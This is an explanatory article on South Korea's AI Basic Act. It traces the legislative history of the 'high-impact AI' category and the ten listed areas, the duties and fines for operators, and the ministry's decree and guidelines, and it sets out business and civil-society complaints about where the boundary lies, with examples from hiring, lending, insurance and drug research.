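# The dispute over defining "high-impact AI" in South Korea's AI Basic Act

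## What the Act calls high-impact AI and what the label requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. English-language sources often call it the AI Framework Act. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and most of the regulation applies to one category, "high-impact AI". Roughly, that means AI that is used in a sensitive area, such as medical devices, hiring or public services, and that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") enforces the Act and writes the detailed rules under it.

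Koreans have argued over the "high-impact AI" category since before the law passed, and complaints from both businesses and civil society groups stem from the Act's wording. Businesses say they cannot tell which of their products the category covers, and that finding out is expensive. Civil society groups say it leaves too many people unprotected and that the penalties for breaking the rules are too low.

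### From nineteen bills to one

In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) writes that a first attempt to pass an AI law failed in 2024, when eleven bills lapsed with the 21st National Assembly. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission had objected to a clause that set out a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who has helped draft proposals for amending the Act.

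Members of the next Assembly filed nineteen bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both together, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The Assembly's science and ICT committee merged all nineteen on 26 November 2024. When the merged bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, members still disagreed about its scope. The ministry replied that follow-up legislation could come later, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, and the committee's chairman also favored passing the bill now and fixing it by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. The bill had broad support from both sides, according to Kyoungjin Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework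 Act on the Development of AI*.

In October 2024 four civil society groups (the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy) compared eleven of the bills in a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Nine used "high-risk-area AI" and two used "high-risk AI". The groups preferred "high-risk AI" because not every system in a risky area is itself risky, and they thought the law should aim at the ones that are. The committee adopted neither term and switched to "high-impact AI" when it merged the bills.

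The committee's reason for replacing "high-risk" with "high-impact" is hard to establish. Park traces the new term to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died when the Canadian parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote. But his account of the proceedings, which draws on the Assembly's minutes, includes no legislator's reason for the change. The committee may have wanted a softer-sounding term or some distance from the EU, but these are guesses.

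The new term corresponds roughly to "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act, but the Korean scheme is simpler. The EU law has four levels of risk and prohibits AI practices at the highest level. South Korea has no list of prohibited AI practices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025), most obligations in the Korean law apply to high-impact AI, and a lighter set of transparency rules covers generative AI.

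### The text of Article 2(4)

Article 2(4) defines high-impact AI as a system that is used in one of the listed areas and that may endanger or significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The ministry's guidelines later turned these two conditions into a two-stage test.

The areas below follow the order and lettering of *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

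| Item | Area of use | Source of its meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Supplying energy | Energy Act |
| b | Producing drinking water | Drinking Water Management Act |
| c | Setting up and running the system for providing and using health care | Framework Act on Health and Medical Services |
| d | Developing and using medical devices, including digital ones | Medical Devices Act; Digital Medical Products Act |
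| e | Managing and operating nuclear materials and facilities safely | Act on nuclear facility protection and radiological emergencies |
| f | Analysing biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests | The item itself: faces, fingerprints, irises, palm veins and other identifying traits |
| g | Judging or evaluating people in ways that significantly affect their rights and obligations: hiring, loan screening, "etc." | None |
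| h | Main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Traffic Safety Act |
| i | Decisions by national or local government or public institutions that affect the public, such as checking eligibility for a service or collecting charges for it | Act on the Operation of Public Institutions, for which institutions count |
| j | Assessing pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education | Basic Education Act |

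Item (k) lets the government add further areas by presidential decree, without going back to the Assembly, so long as they too have a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights. It does not let the government remove areas from the list.

The translation dates from January 2025, before the Assembly amended the Act. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, describes the amendment, which was promulgated on 20 January 2026. Among other changes, it renamed the presidential AI committee, defined "training data" and strengthened protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments. Park, working from the amended text, lists the same ten areas. CSET's opening line omits the words about endangering people, but this is a translation discrepancy. Shin & Kim included those words in Korean days after the vote, so they were part of the definition from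 the start.

Most of the list had been circulating for months. Nine of the eleven bills in the civil society comparison already had the item on hiring and loan screening, including the word "etc.", but none had pupil assessment.

### "Significant effect" and "etc."

Article 2(4) gives no measure of a significant effect, such as the number of people affected, the size of the loss or the degree of reliance on the machine. It also doesn't specify how probable the effect must be. Park translates the phrase as a system "likely" to have such an effect, while CSET's translation refers to systems with "the potential" to have one, which is a lower bar. For example, software that wrongly refuses one loan applicant in ten thousand has the potential to seriously harm any given applicant but is unlikely to do so. The Korean noun, *uryeo*, means something like "concern" and is compatible with both readings.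 "Significant" modifies "effect" and not "danger", so on a literal reading a small danger to life might be enough.

Item (g) is the most loosely drafted of the ten areas. Eight of them rely on another statute for at least part of their meaning, and the biometrics item defines its own key term, but item (g) does neither. It also defines its area by the significance of the effect, so the two conditions overlap. Deciding whether a system is used in area (g) requires first deciding whether it significantly affects someone's rights, which is most of the test under the other condition.

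The Act puts "etc." (*deung* in Korean) after hiring and loan screening, which makes them examples and leaves the category open. In *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on the "unfamiliar name" of high-impact AI, Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, regards this item as the broadest on the list. He argues that it could also cover staff appraisal, promotion and insurance underwriting. He also warns companies against checking only whether their industry is listed, because the classification depends on how the AI is used. For example, a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is using AI in the hiring area.

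Businesses were calling the term unclear by early December 2024, before the final vote, My Daily's Park Seong-gyu reported at the time. Choi was still making this complaint in 2026, when he told Financial News that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation" and named Article 2(4) as the leading example.

### Who owes the duties, and to whom

The duties fall on two kinds of "operators" under the Act. A developer builds and supplies AI, and a deploying operator offers a product or service that runs on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company with an AI writing service, as a likely deploying operator. A user is a person or organisation that receives an AI product or service, and has none of these duties. An affected person is someone whose safety or basic rights the system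 significantly affects, whether or not that person uses it.

A company that builds and sells software to help diagnose disease is a developer. Under the ministry's interpretation, the hospital that buys the software and runs it on patients' scans is a user. The patient is an affected person, who may never see the software although its output can affect their treatment. A distributor that resold the software to the hospital would be a deploying operator.

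In October 2024, the four groups used this chain to show that most of the bills left it unclear whether a hospital was an operator or a user. The wording of the final Act could still support either answer, since a hospital does, in an ordinary sense, offer a service using someone else's AI. The ministry's guidelines class the hospital as a user, and the groups object that hospitals and employers escape the duties as a result. Lee's car-parts maker would also be a user if it bought its screening software, even though the use falls in a listed area.

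### What an operator has to do

Article 33 requires operators to review whether an AI system is high-impact before offering it or a product built on it. If the answer is unclear, the operator may ask the minister to confirm whether the system is high-impact, and the minister may consult an expert committee. Lee stresses that the review is mandatory and that the ministry expects a company to reach its own view before asking. He advises companies to keep a written record even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because without one they can't show that they did the review.

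Article 31(1) requires the operator to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact AI. In the hospital example, the operator must notify the hospital.

Article 34 holds the heavier duties. In the translation that Park provides, an operator must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan;
- prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used in its development and use, as far as this is technically feasible;
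- draw up and run a plan for protecting users;
- put people in charge of managing and overseeing the AI;
- keep documents that show what it did to make the AI safe and trustworthy.

The presidential AI committee can add to these. The minister sets out the details of each measure in a notice, but may only "recommend" that operators follow them. An operator that has already taken equivalent measures, as defined in the enforcement decree, counts as having complied. It is unclear how much operators must explain, because the duty extends only to what is "technically feasible", which gives the most leeway to the systems that are hardest to explain. The four groups had made this objection to the same phrase in the earlier bills, asking who would be responsible for an important decision made by an AI that nobody could explain.

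Article 35 imposes a weaker duty. Before offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI, an operator must "endeavor" to assess its impact on people's basic rights, but is not required to complete an assessment. Any assessment must take account of groups vulnerable to AI, a requirement the 2026 amendment strengthened. State bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to government have much more reason to complete an assessment than those that don't.

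According to DLA Piper, Article 3(2) also gives affected persons a right to ask for a clear explanation of how an AI system reached its result, as far as is technically and reasonably feasible. This provision is one of the Act's basic principles, and there is no fine for violating it.

Two other categories overlap with high-impact AI. Generative AI produces text, sound, images or other content by imitating the data it was given, and its operators must provide notice and labelling in every area of use. Article 32 sets separate safety duties for models above the decree's computing threshold of 10^26 training operations if they also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad enough risk.

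### What a breach costs

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. DLA Piper lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43(1). An operator can be fined directly for failing to give the advance notice required by Article 31(1) or, if it is a large enough foreign operator, for failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. It can also be fined for failing to obey an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation.

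An operator that breaches Article 34, for example by having no risk management plan or nobody overseeing its system, faces a fine only if it ignores that order. The ministry can investigate under Article 40 and issue the order once it learns of or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint. Shin & Kim described the same sequence in December 2024, so the later amendment did not alter it. An operator can therefore be fined at once for skipping the notice, but gets a chance to correct failures in the far more expensive work of making its system safe before it is fined for them.

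Most of the original bills offered even less. In October 2024 the four groups found that these bills set no penalty for breaching the duties on high-risk AI and at most let the minister recommend compliance. The merged bill added the investigation power, despite objections in the Judiciary Committee that Asia Business Daily reported.

Article 40 does not list Articles 33 and 35 among the duties the ministry can investigate, and breaching them does not trigger a fine. An operator therefore cannot be fined just for never reviewing its product. But if the product is high-impact AI, the operator has probably also failed to give notice, which is punishable by a fine. The ministry is holding back both investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year.

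## How the enforcement decree and guidelines decide what counts

The Act doesn't define a "significant effect", so companies apply a test set by the ministry. The enforcement decree is binding. Ministerial notices rank below it, followed by the guidelines, which contain most of the detail on high-impact AI. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding.

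### From the September draft to the January text

The ministry missed its target of publishing a draft decree by the end of June 2025, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It released the draft on 8 September. Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), a Seoul law firm, counted 34 provisions in it. Drafts of two notices and five guidelines followed on 17 September.

Under the September draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT would judge whether a system was high-impact by how widely people used it, how severe and frequent its risks to basic rights were, and what was particular to the field. The ministry published an updated draft on 12 November and took formal comments until 22 December. Its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, lists nearly the same criteria: the area of use, the effect of the risks on basic rights, their severity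 and frequency, and the features of the field. It sets no threshold for any of them. The drafts differed more on enforcement, as the September draft left the length of the grace period open and the November draft set a minimum of one year.

The final decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree added no areas to the statute's list, although item (k) allowed it to. The ten areas were already in Article 2(4) of the Act, though Biz Hankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* attributes them to the decree. In August 2026, the Hwawoo lawyer Lee Geun-woo was still telling companies to check their systems against the same ten.

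The ministry accepted comments on the guidelines until the day before the Act took effect. It issued them on 22 January and adopted a revised version on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Companies therefore had only drafts to work from until 22 January, and had to check the official version again a week later.

### The two-stage test

The stages follow the two conditions in Article 2(4). The first is whether the system is used in one of the ten listed areas, and the second is whether it has a significant effect or poses a danger. A system must meet both conditions to count as high-impact AI, so a dangerous system outside the ten areas does not qualify.

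BKL's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025) explains how the September draft of the guidelines handled stage two. A company would look at the system's purpose, its functions and the setting in which people use it, then consider how essential the right at stake is and how much the system raises the risk to that right. The draft encouraged companies to use numerical indicators but not to rely on them entirely, and told them to consider "positive effects and social acceptability" as well.

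Article 2(4) doesn't mention such benefits. A company could argue that its system isn't high-impact because it helps far more people than it harms. Accepting that argument would be strange for a law concerned with basic rights, since the people helped are usually not the people harmed. It is unclear how much weight the ministry would give the argument.

Lee Geun-woo gives a more concrete account of the guidelines, listing the risk's reach, seriousness and frequency, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much a person really intervenes. He compares two hiring tools, one that corrects typing errors in CVs and one that scores and ranks applicants. Both pass stage one because hiring is a listed area. The stage-two factors might apply to them as follows.

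| Factor | Tool that corrects typing errors | Tool that ranks applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Every CV the employer runs through it | Every applicant for the job |
| Seriousness | Usually a wrong or clumsy word | A lost chance of a job |
| Frequency | Perhaps many errors, mostly harmless | The same bias in every round of hiring |
| Consequences of malfunction | A reader can often spot the mistake | A good applicant falls below the cut-off and nobody notices |
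| Human intervention | A recruiter still reads and judges the CV | Depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking |

In Lee Geun-woo's view, the first tool, the error-corrector, only assists a person's judgment, while the second in effect decides who is rejected. But the answer depends on how an employer uses the software. If an employer automatically rejected everyone whose CV contained more than three typing errors, the error-corrector would also be used to select applicants.

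Companies are most likely to use the last row of the table to try to avoid high-impact status, by arguing that a person makes the final decision. Suppose that 500 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a manager approves the top 20 for interview. The manager signs the decision, but nobody has read the other 480 applications. Lee Geun-woo doubts that a signature rules out a significant effect when staff just adopt the AI's ranking. He adds that a system that gives the manager only an "approve" button can make the company's position worse, because it leaves a record that the human involvement was a formality.

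The manager would have a stronger case if they read some of the applications below the cut-off, saw the reasons for the scores and sometimes changed the order. How much of this is enough is a matter of judgment.

A developer has to review its product before offering it, but the degree of human intervention depends on how each employer later uses it. The same ranking software could be high-impact at a company that follows its rankings blindly, but arguably not at one that treats them as a second opinion. A careful developer would probably assume its product is high-impact or restrict its use by contract. Lee Geun-woo recommends that companies using another firm's AI get a contractual right to see the developer's conclusion and the documents behind it.

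Under the guidelines, human intervention counts against high-impact status, but it is one factor among several, and the risk has to be significant. This matches neither of the positions Biz Hankook reported from when the Act took effect. Some people in and around the industry wanted to limit the category to systems that make final decisions with no human involved, while others wanted it to include every algorithm that could infringe basic rights.

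Biz Hankook's specific example of high-impact AI was automated driving at "Level 4 or higher", in which the vehicle needs no human to intervene, though it did not attribute the example to the ministry. The same article also names medicine, recruitment and loan screening as fields in which a system could qualify. Level 4 driving is an easy case under the test because transport is a listed area, a malfunction can kill, and there is no driver to correct it, so the example gives little guidance on the ranking tool.

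### Asking the ministry to decide

On 22 January 2026, the ministry opened an online channel for confirmation requests under Article 33. According to Lee Geun-woo, an application includes a description of the product or service, an outline of the training data, and other documents.

Under the November draft of the decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to answer. It can extend this once, by another 30 days, if it notifies the operator in writing of the reason and length. Lee Geun-woo advises companies to allow for the wait in their launch schedules. In its November press release, the ministry promised to settle the criteria for each sector with the ministry responsible for that sector.

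Companies can get less formal help from a free support desk run by the ministry and specialist agencies. The desk gives advice but does not rule on whether a system is high-impact. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 117 were about high-impact status, second only to the 212 about transparency duties. The figures show that many companies were unsure, but they do not show how many had systems near the boundary.

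The ministry does not appear to have published the outcome of any formal confirmation request. This matters more than it would under a law with precise definitions, because decided cases are the best guide to how the ministry weighs the factors in a test that has several. Without such cases, each company has to start from the guidelines' examples. Cho also quotes Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who wants the criteria for a "significant effect" in the Act or another binding rule instead of a notice. That would make the criteria harder for the ministry to change, but not necessarily more precise.

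### When another law is enough

Article 26(5) of the November draft treats an operator of high-impact AI as having met its duties under the AI Basic Act if it has taken identical or similar measures under another law. The ministry's example is the Digital Medical Products Act. A company that manages the risks of its diagnostic software under that law would not have to write a separate risk management plan for the same risks. The ministry agreed on this approach after consulting the regulators for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, among others. Digital Policy Alert notes that the ministry's guideline on operators' duties also recognises compliance with equivalent laws.

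The software still counts as high-impact AI under the rule. The rule is in the decree's article on the duties in Article 34 of the Act, so it probably does not remove the separate duty to notify users in advance. It also does not specify how similar two measures have to be. A financial regulator's rules on credit models, for instance, might cover the accuracy of a lender's software but not how the lender explains a refusal.

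Similarly, Article 26(2) of the draft treats a deploying operator as having fulfilled its duties once the developer has fulfilled its own. In the hospital example, the distributor that resells diagnostic software could rely on the developer's compliance.

The same article requires operators to post their measures on their websites, apart from trade secrets, and give the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. They must keep the documents for five years. Under Article 27, an impact assessment must cover, among other things, the groups and rights affected, how people use the system, and what the operator will do to prevent or repair harm. One of the ministry's examples is sex discrimination against job applicants, which a ranking tool could cause.

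### The dispute over delay

At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked that the Act's support for industry begin first and that its regulatory parts have a grace period of two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to enforce such a law in full and that the burden would fall on the entire industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

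Participants also worried that competitors could abuse the ministry's power to inspect a company based on a complaint. Article 31 of the November draft partly addressed this by letting the ministry decline to investigate if a complaint has an improper purpose or if the ministry already has enough evidence.

In April 2025 a group of lawmakers proposed a bill to suspend the Act's regulatory provisions until January 2029, three years after the Act took effect. The National Human Rights Commission objected, and on 1 September it announced a resolution asking the Speaker of the Assembly to consider the bill carefully, as MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports. The Commission considered the provisions necessary for transparency, safety and reliability at every stage from planning an AI system to operating it.

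The government chose the grace period instead, and the Act took effect on schedule. Seungmin Helen Lee attributes this to the requests for more time and to the EU's difficulties in applying its AI Act on time. In a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply.

The bill would have suspended the duties, whereas the grace period suspends only the penalties. An operator of high-impact AI has had to give notice and manage risks since 22 January 2026, as Lee Geun-woo points out to companies that think otherwise. The difference matters less in practice, because an operator that ignores its duties during the grace period faces little risk from the ministry. An analysis of the September draft published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, went further, calling the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" and accusing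 the government of delaying the law's consequences and minimising its reach.

Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, defended the light approach. He told Biz Hankook that 80 to 90% of the Act was about promoting industry and that the ministry would at first help companies adapt. He also contrasted the Act's maximum fine with the EU's, which is 35 million euros or 7% of revenue, whichever is higher.

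The EU has since postponed its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 through its "Digital Omnibus" amendment, according to Lee Kwang-wook's *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a column by another Hwawoo lawyer. If the Korean grace period ends in January 2027, the earliest possible date, the ministry could begin fining operators more than ten months before those EU requirements apply. The government had already left room to extend the grace period in view of the EU's timetable, so the postponement strengthens industry's argument for an extension. Seungmin Helen Lee instead recommends a phased start to enforcement with higher fines.

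### What the government has done since

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, and the provisions that needed a revised decree came into force on 21 July 2026. They mainly promote the use of AI. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when buying goods and services, and the government can help with the cost of AI products, support start-ups through a state venture fund and license AI research institutes, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). For procurement purposes, suppliers can obtain official confirmation that a product uses AI, but Lee Kwang-wook warns that this is separate from confirmation of high-impact status.

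The amendments also define "AI-vulnerable groups", and the revised decree includes job seekers among them. The ministry included them because it was concerned that job seekers, farmers and others might lack access to expensive, powerful AI services, not because of hiring software. None of these changes altered the test for high-impact AI.

Members of the Assembly have proposed changes to the list itself. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, An Se-jun (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would add AI that significantly affects decisions about workers' placement, tasks and personnel management.

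To bring some order to AI lawmaking, the presidential AI committee, now called the National AI Strategy Committee, adopted a legislative framework on 6 November that gives priority to amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws over writing new ones. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reports that lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. One of the framework's four aims is to make the law more predictable for operators. Another is to fill the gap in defence and security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports plans for separate legislation in that area. The framework guides future lawmaking and does not change Article 2(4). Ten days after its adoption, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, was still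 criticising the Act as unclear about who owes which duties, according to Kim's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026).

The ministry put its notice on high-impact operators' duties out for comment in March 2026 but had still not issued it by late October. In the meantime, operators have had to rely on the decree and the non-binding guidelines.

In September the ministry began revising the guidelines on confirmation and operators' duties, to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. It aims to finish in January 2027 and to publish the new versions by the end of June, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the revision as part of responsible development, which he preferred to slowing AI down. The grace period can also end as early as January 2027. Unless the ministry extends it, even a short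 delay to the guidelines would expose operators to fines before they had seen the clearer criteria.

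## Loan screening, in-house AI and drug research: the business complaint that the boundary is unclear

Until the ministry issues clearer criteria in 2027, companies have to classify their own products. Many are unsure whether their use of AI is high-impact. Some are also unsure whether they are operators, and the Act imposes no duties on companies that aren't, however risky their AI.

### A bank that builds its own AI

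Article 2(4) names loan screening, but Kang Ji-won, the BKL lawyer who criticised the Act in November 2026, thinks the Act may not clearly cover a bank that scores applicants with AI it built itself. As Kim Dong-won reports, Kang's argument is based on the word "provide", which appears in the Act's definitions of both kinds of operator. The bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could argue that it isn't a developer. It could also argue that it isn't a deploying operator, because no other company supplied the AI.

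Kang calls this reading unrealistic and wants the law to rule it out. The list of high-impact areas gives a good reason to reject it, because lenders are the ones who screen loans, and the Assembly is unlikely to have named loan screening if it meant to leave out every lender with its own software. But Articles 31 and 34 bind only operators, and the list doesn't make a bank an operator just because its AI is high-impact.

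If the bank is an operator and the applicant is the user of its service, the bank has to tell the applicant in advance that AI will screen the application. It also has the Article 34 duties, such as planning how it will explain the result. If the bank isn't an operator, none of these duties apply. Kang is most concerned about the notice, because applicants need to know that a bank used AI before they can contest the result or ask for redress.

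If a bank bought its AI instead, and the ministry treated it like the hospital that buys diagnostic software, the bank would be a user and the vendor would be a developer with duties under Article 34. The vendor would have to manage the system's risks, though the applicant still wouldn't be entitled to notice. On the reading that worries Kang, if the bank built the same software itself, there would be no operator at all.

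A bank that accepts that it is an operator might still try to avoid giving notice. According to Lee Kwang-wook, AI used only for an operator's internal work is exempt. Loan screening happens inside the bank, but it decides whether a member of the public can borrow, so it would be hard to call it purely internal.

Applicants have some protection under another law, the Personal Information Protection Act. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or ask for an explanation of it, according to a 2024 client note by Hwawoo. A bank could probably avoid this by having an employee look at the AI's score and make the final decision. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) also introduced updated AI guidelines for the financial sector in June 2026, but these can't make a bank an operator under the AI Basic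 Act.

Large companies worry that the Act covers too much in-house AI. On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, announced that it had sent the ministry 19 proposals based on its members' views. The first was about in-house AI, according to Park Dong-hae's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). More companies are building AI for their own staff and affiliates, and the federation says it is unclear whether the Act treats them as operators. The question is harder for corporate groups because each affiliate is a separate legal entity, so sharing software with one could count as providing it.

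The federation wants the ministry to treat in-house AI separately from commercial services, and to count sharing among affiliates as internal if it meets security and management requirements. But its request leaves out high-impact AI. Granting it would not exempt the bank's loan-screening AI or settle whether the bank is an operator.

### Insurance, investment and personnel decisions

Kang says companies also can't tell how far item (g), on judgments that affect people's rights and obligations, extends beyond hiring and loan screening. The unclear cases include insurance pricing, automated investment and other personnel decisions. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties adds to the confusion because its summary of the ten areas lists only hiring and loan screening for this one, without the "etc." The omission is probably shorthand, and a non-binding guideline can't narrow the Act.

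Lee Geun-woo's example was underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to accept a customer. Refusing someone cover is much like refusing them a loan. Insurance pricing is less clear. A premium is an obligation, so the wording fits, but the effect depends on the amount. Adding 2% to someone's car insurance is probably not a significant effect, but tripling the price of health cover for someone with a chronic illness may amount to refusing them. The same pricing model could do both, and neither the Act nor the decree sets a cut-off.

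Item (g) fits automated investment less well than hiring or lending, because software that trades shares for a customer evaluates shares rather than a person. A company could reasonably conclude that the item doesn't apply. But the wording doesn't require the judgment to be about a person, and a run of bad trades can wipe out someone's savings. If the item does apply, it is at least clear that the company owes the duties, because it is an operator offering the customer an AI service.

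Ranking staff for promotion affects their pay and status much as ranking applicants does, and Lee Geun-woo thinks it could qualify as high-impact. Allocating tasks is harder to classify, since each decision is small but together they can determine what a worker earns. An Se-jun reports that Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members proposed the bill that would add such decisions to the definition. The bill would give companies only weak evidence that the Act doesn't cover these uses yet, because a proposal from eleven members in 2026 doesn't show what the Assembly meant in 2024. An employer that builds its own appraisal software could also use the bank's argument to deny that it is an operator.

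Kang is asking the government to define the scope of high-impact AI well enough for companies to predict it, not to classify all these services as high-impact. Kang says companies are meanwhile considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

### Early-stage drug research

Drug companies use AI to search for promising compounds and to predict which ones will be toxic. The ministry's guidelines exclude AI used as a research and development tool from the duties on high-impact AI, but the federation says companies can't tell whether these uses qualify for the exclusion.

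Toxicity prediction before clinical trials is probably not high-impact under the Act, even without the exclusion. The Act's two medical areas cover the provision of health care and medical devices, and neither mentions developing medicines. At this stage, there are also no patients whom a wrong prediction could directly harm.

It is less clear when the exclusion stops applying. The same model might later help choose the dose for volunteers in a clinical trial, where an error could injure someone. The federation avoids this problem by asking the ministry to name only preclinical toxicity prediction and research data analysis as examples that are not high-impact. The ministry could do this in its guidelines without reducing any patient's protection. The federation also wants a single desk where companies can get the views of the health ministry and the drug regulator together.

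### A general-purpose tool put to a high-impact use

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant for general office work, and a recruitment firm builds it into a service that ranks job applicants for employers. *CCIA Views on Proposed Enforcement Decree for South Korea's AI Law* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US technology trade group, argued that the recruitment firm should bear the duties in such a case, because otherwise the developer would be liable for changes it neither intended nor controlled.

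The ministry's guidelines are largely consistent with this. Under the guideline on operators' duties, an operator that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system and offers that system to others becomes the developer of high-impact AI. The final decree makes part of this legally binding. The November draft let a deploying operator rely on the developer's compliance unless it made a "significant functional change" to the system. Article 27(3) of the final decree lists a marked change in the system's original purpose or use as an example of such a change.

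Deploying operators also adapt AI without changing its purpose. Companies inevitably fine-tune AI, which means training an existing model further for their own needs. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said in its December 2025 submission on the draft decree that it was unclear when fine-tuning becomes a significant functional change. Under the guideline, companies should weigh changes in performance, safety, purpose, context and reliability together. On that basis, teaching a hiring tool a client's job titles probably isn't a significant change, but retraining it to predict which applicants will resign within a year might be.

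BSA also objected that the draft could excuse deploying operators from duties that only they can carry out, such as human oversight. The final decree largely fixes this. Deploying operators can rely on the developer for risk management, explanation and user protection, but they must still arrange human oversight and keep documents.

The rule still leaves a gap when the customer is not an operator. If an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, the employer isn't offering an AI product to anyone, so the rule doesn't make it a developer. The company behind the chatbot may never learn of the use. In its October proposals, the federation asked that a company that turns general office AI into a high-impact service be responsible for risk management. This would confirm the rule for the recruitment firm but would not cover the employer.

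### Evidence of the burden

The best-known figure comes from a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support group. Only two companies (2%) had a response plan and were preparing, according to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. Another 48.5% didn't know the details of the Act and weren't prepared, and 48.5% knew about the Act but hadn't prepared enough.

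The survey doesn't show that the high-impact boundary was the main cause. When Startup Alliance asked which provision was the most restrictive, 27.7% chose safety and reliability certification, 23.8% chose dataset transparency and 17.8% chose the rules on high-risk AI. "Unclear standards" was the most common complaint about these provisions, and the criteria for high-impact AI were among the examples. But certification isn't compulsory. Under Article 30(3), operators offering high-impact AI need only "endeavour" to obtain it, as BSA noted in October 2025. Some start-ups may therefore have worried because they didn't know the law well rather than because it was vague.

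The 2% figure was also published before the final decree and guidelines, so it doesn't show how many start-ups have plans now. It may come from the online survey of 101 AI start-ups that Startup Alliance ran from 10 to 19 September 2025 for an earlier report on AI policy. If so, some companies answered before the ministry released its draft guidelines on 17 September.

For *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, Asia Business Daily interviewed the only policy employee at one start-up. He had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to review, which left him almost no time for other work. The pages covered the Act's other duties as well as those on high-impact AI. Jeong Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance said start-ups were increasingly treating their technology as high-impact from the development stage to be safe. If so, the unclear boundary also burdens companies that fall outside it, but she gave no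 figures.

In the help desk's more recent figures, reported by Cho Byeo-ri, about a quarter of online consultations (117 of 461) concerned high-impact status, so companies were evidently still uncertain eight months after the guidelines came out. The figures do not measure cost, since a consultation could be a quick question or follow weeks of legal work. They may also understate the uncertainty. A start-up representative told Asia Business Daily that smaller companies find it harder to make enquiries and submit internal material to the government.

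### Clearer rules and fewer rules

Business groups present many of their requests as clarification, but some would also shrink the category or remove duties.

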